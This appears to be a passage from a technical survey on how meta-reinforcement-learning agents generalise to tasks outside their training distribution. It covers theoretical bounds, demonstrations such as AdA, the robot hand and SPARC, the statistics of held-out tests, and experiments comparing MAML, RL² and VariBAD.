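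Ye and colleagues leave open what happens when the test tasks come from a different distribution. For example, if the new task is not on the agent's list, identify-then-commit still eliminates candidates until one is left. It then follows that candidate's policy in every remaining episode, and no theorem limits the loss.

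## Theorems about tasks that differ from the training tasks

When a new task does not come from the training distribution, a theorem needs some other assumption that relates it to the training tasks. Without such an assumption, no amount of training can guarantee performance on the new task.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ye and colleagues mention the extreme case in which every tabular task is equally likely, so training gives no information that would reduce regret on the next one. (A tabular task has finitely many states and actions, so a table can list its rewards and transitions.) Suppose the reward table has 50 entries, each paying 0 or 1, and all $2^{50}$ ways of filling it are equally likely, as if a fair coin toss set each entry. If an agent has trained on a million such tables and tried 49 entries of a new one, the last entry still pays 1 with probability one half, as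 it would for an untrained agent.

The training tasks and the new task come from the same distribution here, but nothing the agent learns on one task helps it on another. Training helps about as little on a task outside the distribution's support, unless one assumes that the regularities of the training tasks extend to it.

For an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule, this can be derived on the circle. Let $\varphi$ be the angle of the goal, measured from the right. The initial belief $b_0(\varphi)$ is constant between $-45°$ and $45°$ and zero everywhere else. Tamar and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to a whole history $h$ at once, which on the circle gives

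$$b(\varphi\mid h)=\frac{P(h\mid\varphi)\,b_0(\varphi)}{\int P(h\mid\varphi')\,b_0(\varphi')\,d\varphi'}$$

For a goal at the top of the circle, $b_0(90°)=0$. The numerator in Bayes' rule is then zero for every history, however well that goal explains it, so the agent's belief in that goal stays at zero.

With exact rewards, the formula leaves the belief undefined after one step. If the agent moves 0.1 to the right, the top goal is 1.005 away, while every training goal is between 0.900 and 0.932 away, so the denominator is also zero. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) allows the belief to be any distribution in this case, such as the initial one. The theory therefore does not constrain what the agent does next.

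Noisy rewards keep the belief defined but do not correct it. The agent comes to favour the training goals that best fit its readings, and these depend on where it stands. From the upper end of the training arc, the top goal and the goal at $0°$ are the same distance away, 0.765.

Giving the top goal a small positive weight at the start would solve the problem, given enough time. Simchowitz and colleagues call this the "grain of truth" argument. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the top goal starts with a millionth of the weight of the goal at $45°$. After its first step, the agent needs about 52 readings from that spot, on average, before the two goals have equal weight. But a designer has to supply the initial weight, so they have to know which tasks to include.

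RL² and VariBAD only approximate Bayes' rule, so they might do better or worse than exact Bayesian updating on a history unlike those seen in training. Gradient-based methods do not maintain a belief distribution over tasks and can in principle solve any task eventually, but this does not limit what happens in the first few episodes.

### A bound that allows a shift

Liu lets the test distribution $Q$ differ from the training distribution $P$. The agent trains on $N$ independent draws $M_1,\dots,M_N$ from $P$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Liu proves that

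$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{test}}\right]\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\underbrace{\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)}}_{\text{mismatch}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:N})}{N}}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{N}}}_{\text{adaptation}}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Both are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The sampling term is large if the meta-trained parameters $\theta$ encode details of the particular training tasks. It shrinks as $N$ grows if this information grows more slowly than $N$. The adaptation term measures how much information each adapted policy $\phi_i$ contains about its task beyond what $\theta$ already contains.

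The adaptation term stays positive even with unlimited training tasks. Liu gives this as the reason meta-reinforcement learning cannot be perfectly unbiased, but a positive upper bound does not show that any error remains. The term is largest for agents that adapt well. If two tasks are equally likely and the agent ends up with a different policy for each, every adapted policy carries about $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. The term is then 1.18 times the largest possible return, so the whole bound is vacuous even without a shift.

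A shorter argument avoids the term. The expected return after adaptation on a task lies between 0 and the maximum return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the standard information bound applies to it directly. The sampling error is at most $\sqrt{I(\theta;M_{1:N})/2N}$ times the maximum return, and this bound already accounts for adaptation.

The mismatch term is more informative about shifts. The divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ over training tasks, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a task in training and at test time. No return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is vacuous once $D$ reaches half a nat, where $\sqrt{2D} = 1$.

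To see how large a shift that is, suppose a share $w$ of test tasks comes from the training distribution and the rest are tasks that training could not produce. Every training task then has $q=wp$, so the divergence is $\ln(1/w)$. For comparison, an elementary bound shows that this shift lowers the average return by at most $1-w$ of the maximum, because the agent performs as it does on new training-distribution tasks on the share $w$ and can lose at most the maximum return on each of the others.

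| Share of test tasks from the training distribution | Divergence in nats | Liu's mismatch term, as a share of maximum return | Elementary bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 46% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.223 | 67% | 20% |
| 61% | 0.494 | 99% | 39% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 118% | 50% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

Liu's bound gives no information when the share of test tasks that come from the training distribution is below about 0.61. The elementary bound is tighter at every share, but it also gives no information when the share is zero. Improving on the elementary bound requires an assumption about how the agent behaves on the unfamiliar tasks.

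The half-nat threshold comes from the form of Liu's bound. A shift reduces the return by at most the maximum return times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives two upper limits on this distance, $\sqrt{D/2}$ and $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. At half a nat, $\sqrt{D/2}$ is 0.5, so a shift of that size reduces the return by at most half the maximum. According to *On $f$-Divergences* (2018), $\sqrt{D/2}$ is the tighter limit up to about 1.594 nats. Beyond that, $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$ is tighter, and it stays below 1 for every finite divergence.

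But the divergence is often infinite. If the test distribution is the training arc rotated by one degree, one training goal in 90 never occurs at test time. This is enough to make $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ infinite, while the total variation distance is only 0.011. Both measures also ignore how far a new goal is from the old ones, so a goal one degree past the end of the arc counts the same as a goal on the far left.

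Liu also splits the divergence into parts due to starting states, transitions and rewards, and sees an advantage in being able to tell which component causes the loss. But the transition and reward parts are multiplied by the number of steps. In an episode of 100 steps, these two divergences must sum to less than 0.005 nats at every state and action for the bound to remain informative.

A separate theorem covers a version of gradient-based meta-learning that adds random noise to each update. The theorem replaces the two information terms with quantities computed from the variability of the gradients and the amount of noise, and leaves the mismatch term unchanged.

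### Testing on part of the training range

Suppose an agent trains on goals from the whole circle and is then tested only on goals in the right-hand quarter. This should be easy, since the agent has trained on goals like these. But the mismatch term is infinite, because three quarters of the training goals have probability zero at test time.

Liu therefore proves a separate bound for test tasks that form a subset of the training tasks. Imagine that the training tasks come in pairs, and that a coin toss decides which member of each pair the agent trains on and which it leaves aside. Let $U_i$ be the result of the toss for pair $i$, and $f_i$ the difference in return between the two members, where a member counts only if it is the target task. If $f_i$ reveals little about $U_i$, the agent does about as well on tasks it left aside as on tasks it trained on. For a target task with $n_{\text{target}}$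 relevant training tasks, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{target}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sqrt{2\,I(f_i;U_i\mid M_{1:N})}}{1-\gamma}$$

on average. A pair that does not include the target has $f_i=0$ and adds nothing to the sum, and it does not increase $n_{\text{target}}$ either. Unrelated training tasks can therefore tighten the bound only indirectly, by making the agent's results on relevant tasks depend less on which ones it trained on. Liu warns that the bound may even get worse if the number of training tasks grows and the number of relevant ones doesn't. This does not prove that broad training is useless, since the agent may improve while the bound stays the same.

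A simpler bound limits the failure rate itself. If no task is more than $C$ times as likely at test time as in training, the failure rate at test time is at most $C$ times the rate on the training distribution. Moving from goals on the whole circle to goals on a quarter of it gives $C=4$, so a 1% average failure rate can rise to at most 4%. If an agent trained only on the right-hand quarter and nine in ten goals now fall in the top ten degrees of that arc, $C$ is 8.1. If that agent had passed the earlier test on 1,000 fresh tasks, the 0.46% limit on its failure rate would rise to 3.8% after this shift. If the test distribution includes tasks outside the support of the training distribution, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

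### Acting on the wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much an agent loses if it starts from the wrong prior, meaning the wrong distribution over tasks. They mainly study Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems. At each step the agent draws one task at random from its current belief and takes the action that would be best in that task. Let $P$ be the true distribution of tasks, $P'$ the prior that the agent uses, $T$ the number of decisions, and $B$ the largest difference between the average rewards of two actions in one task. The expected loss compared with using the correct prior is at most

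$$2T^2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

where TV is the total variation distance. In the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues first show that the wrong belief at any step differs from the correct one by at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ on average. So the chance that the wrong prior changes the agent's action at some point is at most $2T\,\mathrm{TV}$, and a changed course can lose at most $TB$.

This bound is informative only if the total variation distance is below $1/(2T)$, which is 5% for ten decisions and 0.5% for a hundred. The loss can in fact grow with the square of $T$. For problems with many more actions than decisions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors at a small distance $\epsilon$ for which Thompson sampling loses almost $\epsilon T^2/2$.

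An exactly Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive than Thompson sampling to a change in the task distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the distribution from $P$ to $P'$ changes the average return of any fixed strategy by at most $T\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$. The average return on $P$ of the best strategy for $P'$ is therefore within $2T\cdot\mathrm{TV}$ of the optimum. With ten decisions and a distance of 5%, the loss is at most 1 out of 10, whereas the bound for Thompson sampling is already vacuous. Meta-training is meant to produce Bayes-optimal behaviour but does not guarantee it. If the two distributions have no tasks in common, both bounds are vacuous.

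Unlike Liu's mismatch term, total variation is never infinite, but Liu objects that it lumps all differences between the environments together. *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update* proves a similar result for bandits whose average rewards are linear functions of known features and whose priors are Gaussian. If the assumed prior is close enough to the true one, performance is close to what the true prior would give.

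In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues used six arms with correlated payouts and ten pulls per task. A learner that used 5,000 tasks to estimate both the average payouts and their correlations ended up performing about as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior. Another learner estimated only the averages, and its performance levelled off much lower.

### When similar tasks are still hard

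Instead of comparing distributions, one can assume that the tasks themselves are similar. The classical result of this kind is the simulation lemma. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state it for tasks with $T$ steps in which the total reward is at most 1. Suppose that at every state and action the rewards of two tasks differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their next-state probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation. For any policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from the current state,

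$$\left|V_{M_1}(\pi)-V_{M_2}(\pi)\right|\le(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})\,T$$

If two tasks differ by 0.0005 at each of 100 steps, a policy that works in one loses at most 0.1 in the other. This also holds for tasks outside the support, but only when the differences per step are much smaller than $1/T$.

Context-based agents are harder to analyse because they also react to the rewards they observe. If rewards are exact, a tiny difference can change every later action. Noise makes nearby tasks harder to tell apart. For example, the distances from any position to the goal at the end of the training arc and to a goal one degree further out differ by at most 0.0175. With a noise level of 0.1, each observed reward therefore adds at most 0.0152 nats to the KL divergence $D$ between the two tasks, or 0.152 nats over ten steps. By the inequality $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D/2}$, the probability of any given behaviour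 differs by at most 0.28 between the two goals, whatever network the agent uses. Over 100 steps the limit rises to about 0.87, and for a goal on the far left the method gives no useful limit.

Malik and colleagues ask whether tasks that differ by about $1/T$ are still similar enough if they also have other things in common. They prove that their first condition, Weak Proximity, is not enough. This condition requires the tasks to share their states and actions, with rewards within $\xi_r$ and transitions within $\xi_{tr}$ of each other. It also requires a single policy that, from the starting state, comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return in every task.

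Their counterexample is a binary tree with $T$ levels, in which each action moves the agent down to the left or to the right. Halfway down there are $2^{T/2-1}$ subtrees. In every task, each subtree contains exactly one path that gives the full reward of 1, spread over steps in amounts of order $1/T$. This path leads to the same leaf in every task in one subtree, but its position changes from task to task in all the others. The route to the fixed leaf is optimal in every task, so Weak Proximity holds with $\alpha=0$. A route through any other subtree receives almost no reward on average.

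Any single task is easy to solve. The agent picks a subtree, finds where the rewards start, and follows them. But solving a task this way doesn't reveal which subtree is special, so the agent has to check subtrees until it finds the special one. With 100 levels, there are about $5.6\times10^{14}$ subtrees. The agent faces this search even if it can sample as many tasks as it likes and inspect any state directly.

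Malik and colleagues put the number of queries needed at order $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ or $2^d$, whichever is smaller, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. The tree as described seems to require only about $|\mathcal{A}|^{T/2}$ queries, because one query per subtree is enough once the agent knows where the rewards start in the ordinary subtrees. Both counts are exponential.

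The result means that meta-training can take exponentially many queries to make new tasks substantially faster to solve, even though an untrained agent can solve each of these tasks in a number of queries polynomial in $T$. A similar construction works when the tasks have the same rewards and their transitions differ by about $1/T$. In all of these examples, the new task comes from the training distribution, so similarity between tasks is too weak an assumption even without a distribution shift.

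The stronger condition, Strong Proximity, requires one policy to be near-optimal from every state in every task. This rules out the tree, because no single policy can follow paths that move. If the tasks also share deterministic transitions, Malik and colleagues give an efficient algorithm:

1. At the current state, the agent tries each action in many sampled tasks and adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return still available in that task.
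2. It averages these totals over the tasks and commits to the action with the highest average.
3. It moves to the next state, which is the same in every task because the transitions are shared, and repeats the process.

In the tree, the averages in the first step are misleading because almost every subtree offers a return of 1 in every task, but the path to it differs from task to task. Under Strong Proximity, the shared policy comes close to the best remaining return from any state, so an action with a high average is good for all tasks.

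If the estimates are accurate to within $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the resulting policy is within $\epsilon+3\alpha T+3\beta T$ of the best average return. Each step needs $(T^2/\epsilon^2)\ln(2T|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)$ sampled tasks, which is about 67,000 for ten steps, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence. The size of the reward differences does not appear in the bound. But with 100 steps, the bound is vacuous if the shared policy falls short by $\alpha=0.0034$.

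The condition is also very restrictive for meta-reinforcement learning, because if one policy is good in every task, there is almost nothing to adapt to. The circle tasks do not meet it, since no fixed policy can walk to every goal. Malik and colleagues call their positive result preliminary and the setting a toy. They suggest that the necessary and sufficient condition lies between the two conditions.

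### Whether worst cases matter in practice

Worst cases, such as a kitchen where a household robot must find one fixed path hidden among $10^{14}$ others, may well be rare, and some theorems give better bounds for easier distributions. Ye and colleagues show that if the probability of the $i$-th most likely task falls exponentially with $i$, the number of tasks that Policy Collection-Elimination has to cover grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. They expect real distributions to be concentrated in roughly this way, but they present no data to support this, and their theorem assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

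To turn "rare" into a guarantee, one has to put a number on it. Let $f$ be the agent's failure rate on the training distribution. Let $q$ be the probability that a real task is more than $C$ times as likely in deployment as in training, which includes every task that training could not produce. The failure rate in deployment is then at most

$$Cf+q$$

With $f=0.46\%$, $C=4$ and $q=2\%$, the bound is 3.84%. It holds for any agent, even if the tasks are not similar, but calculating it requires knowing $C$ and $q$.

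A developer could try to estimate both from a sample of real tasks. This requires independent draws from the situations the agent will meet, and a way to tell how likely the simulator was to produce each one. That is feasible for a warehouse with a fixed set of layouts, but much harder for homes, where it is unclear which features of a kitchen matter to the agent. Conditions must also stay the same after the developer takes the sample. In $q$, every unfamiliar task counts as a failure. To improve on that assumption, the developer would need to know how far those tasks are from the training tasks and how quickly the agent's performance declines with that distance.

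Ye and colleagues conclude that, for tasks where large regret is intolerable, it is more important to find a training environment close to the target and improve the policy there than to train on a diverse set of environments and hope that the agent generalises.

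## Large demonstrations of success on unseen tasks

Meta-trained agents often do far better on new tasks than any theorem guarantees. The landmark example is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind trained to solve unfamiliar problems within minutes in a simulated 3D world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players. Later agents have driven cars and played text games that they had not encountered in training. How far these results carry over to other new tasks depends on how the researchers chose their test tasks.

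### AdA on 1,000 fresh tasks

AdA is a context-based agent that follows the RL² approach. It uses a transformer and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. It acts from a first-person view in XLand 2.0, a landscape with coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of production rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come near each other. The rules are often hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and some rules are dead ends that use up objects it needs. It gets reward only while the goal is met. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the world resets.

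XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Bauer and colleagues generated 25 billion of them by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules, and trained a network of 353 million parameters for 100 billion steps. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips. A curriculum kept selecting tasks that AdA could not yet do well but could learn from. In a separate comparison, agents trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on new tasks than agents of the same size trained with a pool of 200 million.

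The first test used 1,000 more tasks from the same generator, excluding any whose goal and rules had occurred in training. These tasks are in-distribution, although the curriculum had changed how often AdA practised each kind. AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of them. Learning to adapt did not lower its single-attempt score, which matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts. Agents trained with at most six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts, but training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory extended the improvement to sessions of more than half an hour.

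### Thirty hand-written tasks

To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 single-player tasks that are intuitive to humans and call for many kinds of behaviour. They recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. About 19 people played each task for each number of attempts. The median scores of AdA and the players rose at similar rates as the number of attempts increased. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so it is fairer to compare rates of improvement than the scores themselves.

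None of the 30 tasks occurred in training, but the generator could probably have produced some of them. It chains at most four rules, so tasks that need more lie outside the support of the training distribution. In one of these, Small Workstation, the player has to trigger five rules on top of a high plateau without knocking any of eight objects over the edge. Unlike the human players, AdA solved the version with visible rules, which shows that an agent can succeed outside the support.

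AdA failed on other tasks. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Humans could do this, but AdA could not. In Transform to Transport, the player has to turn an object into something safe to carry, then turn it back at the destination. AdA failed here even after seeing an expert's demonstration from its own point of view, though such demonstrations had helped it on some other tasks. A version of the agent fine-tuned for the hand-written tasks also failed both. Bauer and colleagues suggest these tasks may be too far from the training distribution.

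They also describe situations like Spacer Tool as extremely rare in XLand, so a task like this can be within the support of the training distribution even if the agent has hardly ever practised it.

AdA showed a smaller weakness on two tasks with the same layout. In one, the player has to find a black cube on the left, and in the other, a yellow cube on the right. When given few attempts, AdA did worse on the second, apparently because training had biased it towards black cubes or towards going left.

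### A robot hand and a hundred unseen cars

In an earlier demonstration, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to turn a Rubik's cube with a physical robot hand. They trained it entirely in simulation, on about 13,000 years of experience with varying physics. The real hand is a single task and was not sampled from the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues did not try to match the cube's simulated dynamics to the real ones, so it is unclear whether the training distribution covered the real dynamics.

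The best policy had ten trials on one fixed scramble, which took 43 successful face turns and flips of the cube to solve. It completed the whole sequence in two trials and at least half of it in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the sequence and got halfway twice. Because there were only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the sensor cube's true rate of full success runs from 2.5% to 56%.

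The policy did adapt. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. It was also much more likely to fail during the first few flips, before its memory held much information about the hand and cube, and these early failures are a concern for safety.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of unfamiliar dynamics, using driving policies trained at Sony AI in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. During training, one network encodes the car's specifications, such as mass and power, and a second learns to infer the same encoding from the last 50 observations and actions. At test time the policy uses only the second network, so it has to infer the car's characteristics from how the car responds.

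Grooten and colleagues ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications were. They trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the rest, which therefore lay outside the support. Training and testing used the same tracks. The table gives the share of cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Track | SPARC, training cars | SPARC, unseen cars | Policy without history, unseen cars | Policy given the true specifications, unseen cars |
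|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | 99.8% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Nürburgring | 95.9% | 89.0% | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |

These are strong results for cars selected for being unusual. But much of the success does not depend on adaptation, because a policy with no history finished with 82% to 100% of the unseen cars. On the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, SPARC's failure rate rose from 4% on training cars to 11% on unseen ones.

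Surprisingly, the policy in the last column, which received the exact specifications, did worse than SPARC with unseen cars on two of the three tracks, even though it completed laps with at least 99% of the training cars. Xiong and colleagues had warned that a network with fixed weights may be unable to interpret an unfamiliar task even if it has the right information, and this looks like an example.

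In a second experiment, Grooten and colleagues varied one car's engine power and mass by up to 25% in training and up to 50% in testing. SPARC completed laps in all but one of the settings outside the training range. After a game update changed the simulated physics, it completed laps with more than 95% of the unseen cars.

### Task families and games left out of training

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) leaves whole families of tasks out of training on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its agent succeeded on more than 50% of attempts at the held-out families. The agent's memory is a small model inside the network that takes gradient steps during each episode. These steps reduce a prediction error and do not directly raise the return, so the consistency argument for MAML does not apply to them.

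Jiang and colleagues trained language models on four categories of chore from ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and held out two. On the held-out chores, meta-training gave success rates of 81.0% for cooling an object and putting it away and 50.2% for placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The meta-trained model scored between 89.5% and 100% on new examples from the four training categories. Its success rate dropped less on the cooling chore, which more closely resembles a training chore, heating an object and putting it away.

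*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tests its method, ORBIT, on entire games left out of training. After training on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, a language model had three attempts at each of 256 mazes and 256 Mastermind puzzles. On the third attempt, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the puzzles, up from 22% and 27% before meta-training. A version with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. The results for different model sizes come from whichever checkpoint did best on the third attempt, so they are somewhat optimistic.

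Both games are outside the support of meta-training, but it is harder to call them new to the model, which was almost certainly pretrained on text about Mastermind and mazes. For agents built on language models, the meta-training tasks are only part of the training data, and the rest is hard to list.

### What a held-out test can certify

The limit given earlier for an agent that passes 1,000 fresh tasks is one case of a general formula. An agent that fails on a share $p$ of a generator's tasks passes $n$ independent ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect test:

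$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent succeeds on all $n$ independently sampled test tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. For a perfect score on 30 tasks, the exact limit is 9.5%. Showing that failures occur less than once in a million tasks takes about three million tests without a failure. Any failure raises the limit, and with two failures in 30 tasks it is 19.5%.

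The limit on the failure rate applies only to further tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks. AdA's results on the 1,000 generated tasks therefore support conclusions about other tasks from the XLand generator. The formula does not apply to the 30 hand-written tasks, because their designers picked them for variety and they do not represent a larger population. Individual results on these tasks are still informative. AdA's success on Small Workstation shows that it can handle a longer chain of rules than it trained on, and its failure on Spacer Tool refutes any claim that it handles everything people find easy.

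The developers also have to finalise the agent before they look at the test results. Bauer and colleagues used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose training settings for their best agent, which tends to make those scores too high. For example, an agent with a 10% failure rate has only a 4% chance of passing 30 random tasks without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such agents and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 58%.

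The number $n$ depends on what varies between tests. If ORBIT's 256 mazes are independent draws, they estimate the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on such mazes to within about six percentage points. But the model was tested on only two games, so $n$ is 2 for predicting how it would do on another game. Even if the two games had been chosen at random and the model had played both perfectly, it could still fail on up to 78% of games.

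SPARC's test is different again, because Grooten and colleagues set aside the most unusual cars instead of a random sample. The result is close to a complete count for those cars on those tracks, but it puts no statistical limit on failures with cars added to the game later.

### What medians and averages hide

Most of these studies summarise performance on many tasks in one number. Bauer and colleagues report medians and 20th percentiles. If an agent's 20th-percentile score is 0.5, it scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks, but it could fail completely on the other 200 of the 1,000 tasks. They chose percentiles to measure how many tasks the agent covers without letting outliers dominate. That is reasonable for measuring general ability, but the outliers may matter most for safety.

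One example is the robot hand's performance on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target positions. In seven of the eight results that Akkaya and colleagues list, the median number of targets reached in simulation is 50, the highest possible. The means for these seven range from 33.8 to 46.7. Where the mean is 33.8, the trials that fell short of 50 must have averaged less than 18. On the real robot, the medians for the same seven range from 1 to 42.

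A mean includes every failure, but a few failures can produce the same mean as slightly worse performance on every task. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and count an unfinished lap as 2.0. SPARC's average for unseen cars on the Nürburgring is 1.12, the same as that of an agent that finished every lap 12% slower than the built-in driver. Almost all of SPARC's excess comes from the 11% of laps it didn't finish, and its finished laps were only about 1% slower. The paper avoids this confusion by also reporting the completion rate. Rare failures barely affect a mean. An agent that scores 0.95 on 990 tasks and 0 on ten still averages 0.94.

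The score may also fail to reflect harm. In XLand the agent gets no reward when the goal is unmet, whether it stood still or destroyed every object in reach. Bauer and colleagues also count only the reward from the last attempt. If AdA destroyed everything in its first four attempts and then solved the task perfectly in the fifth, it would get the full score.

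## Controlled experiments on tasks outside the training range

In large demonstrations, it is often unclear whether the test task could have appeared in training. Smaller experiments avoid this by leaving a known range of tasks out of training, such as those on three quarters of a circle, and testing the agent on them. In most of these experiments, agents that keep updating their weights eventually learn the new task, while agents with fixed weights do much worse. Both patterns have exceptions, and none of the experiments establishes a limit on how long learning takes or what can go wrong along the way.

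### What consistency promises

Consistency is the promise that a method will find the best policy for any task, given unlimited data. Xiong and colleagues take the formal version from a 2018 thesis by Chelsea Finn, the first author of MAML:

$$f(\mathcal{D},x)\to y^*\quad\text{as}\quad|\mathcal{D}|\to\infty$$

Here $f$ is the learning method, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data from the task, $x$ is any input, such as a state, and $y^*$ is the correct output, such as the best action. The definition concerns only the limit, so a method can be consistent whether it needs ten episodes or a billion.

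MAML is called consistent because it can keep taking gradient steps on any task. RL² and VariBAD are not, because their fixed weights encode a single rule for choosing actions from the history. That rule could in principle be a general learning algorithm, but meta-training only requires it to work on the training tasks.

Strictly speaking, MAML is not consistent either. Gradient steps can end at a mediocre policy that no small change improves, and the agent can only estimate the gradient from its own episodes, which may never come near a reward. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are typically not consistent in theory. MAML is labelled consistent because gradient descent tends to work well in practice, so they tested whether the label predicts anything about performance on new tasks.

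### The experiment of Xiong and colleagues

Pairing each quarter of the circle used for training with each quarter used for testing gives 16 combinations, 12 of them out-of-distribution. Xiong and colleagues also used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must match a target velocity. They divided the velocities from −3 (backwards) to 3 (forwards) into six ranges. In a harder test, agents trained to match a velocity had to run as far as possible in one direction. The hardest test changed the body, from the half-cheetah to a four-legged "ant" or the reverse.

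They scored each agent by

$$c=\frac{R_{\text{meta}}-R_0}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_0}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the return of the meta-trained agent after adaptation, $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of the same kind of network trained on the test task from scratch, and $R_0$ is the return of an untrained network. A score of 1 means that the agent ended up as good as if it had trained from scratch, and 0 means that it was no better than an untrained one. MAML could take gradient steps for 2 million time steps on the circle, or 20,000 episodes. RL² and VariBAD ran first with fixed weights, as designed, and then in a version that kept updating all their weights on the new task. The table gives average scores over the out-of-distribution combinations.

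| Method | Circle | Circle, sparse rewards | Cheetah, new velocity | Velocity to direction | Cheetah to ant and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², continued updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

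Apart from the column for sparse rewards, the label predicts the results well. The fixed-weight agents were at best slightly better than an untrained network, and they were worse on the circle.

A rough calculation shows how an agent can score below zero. It assumes that the untrained agent hovers around the centre, at distance 1 from every goal, and it ignores walking time. An agent that always walks to the middle of its training quarter would then score about −0.57 on the other three quarters, because it usually ends up further from the goal than if it had stayed at the centre. An agent that walks to the training goal nearest to the real one would score about −0.05. RL² and VariBAD scored between these two, so they did worse than an agent that treats each new task as the most similar training task.

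The size of the shift mattered, and agents generally did better on a neighbouring quarter of the circle than on the opposite one. On the half-cheetah, continued training tended to be faster than starting from scratch if the new velocity was closer to the training velocity than to zero. For example, an agent trained around 1.5 would learn faster at 2.5 than a fresh network, while one trained around −2.5 would learn more slowly at 0.5. On the circle, RL² and VariBAD with continued updates learned more slowly than a fresh network on most of the new quarters, because they first had to unlearn behaviour from meta-training.

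These results come from three training runs per setting, and the score uses the highest point of a smoothed learning curve. An agent that performed badly for most of its 20,000 episodes but well at the end could still score 1.

### When the agent never finds the reward

MAML's score of 0.00 with sparse rewards, which stay at zero until the agent comes close to the goal, is the most instructive failure in the table. In its simplest form, the policy gradient estimated from $N$ episodes is

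$$\nabla_\theta\hat J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$. If every $G_i$ is zero, the estimate is exactly zero and the weights do not change. The next batch of episodes therefore comes from the same policy. Xiong and colleagues found that this is what happened. MAML explored only a narrow area in the direction of its training goals, and the gradients of all its parameters stayed at zero throughout adaptation.

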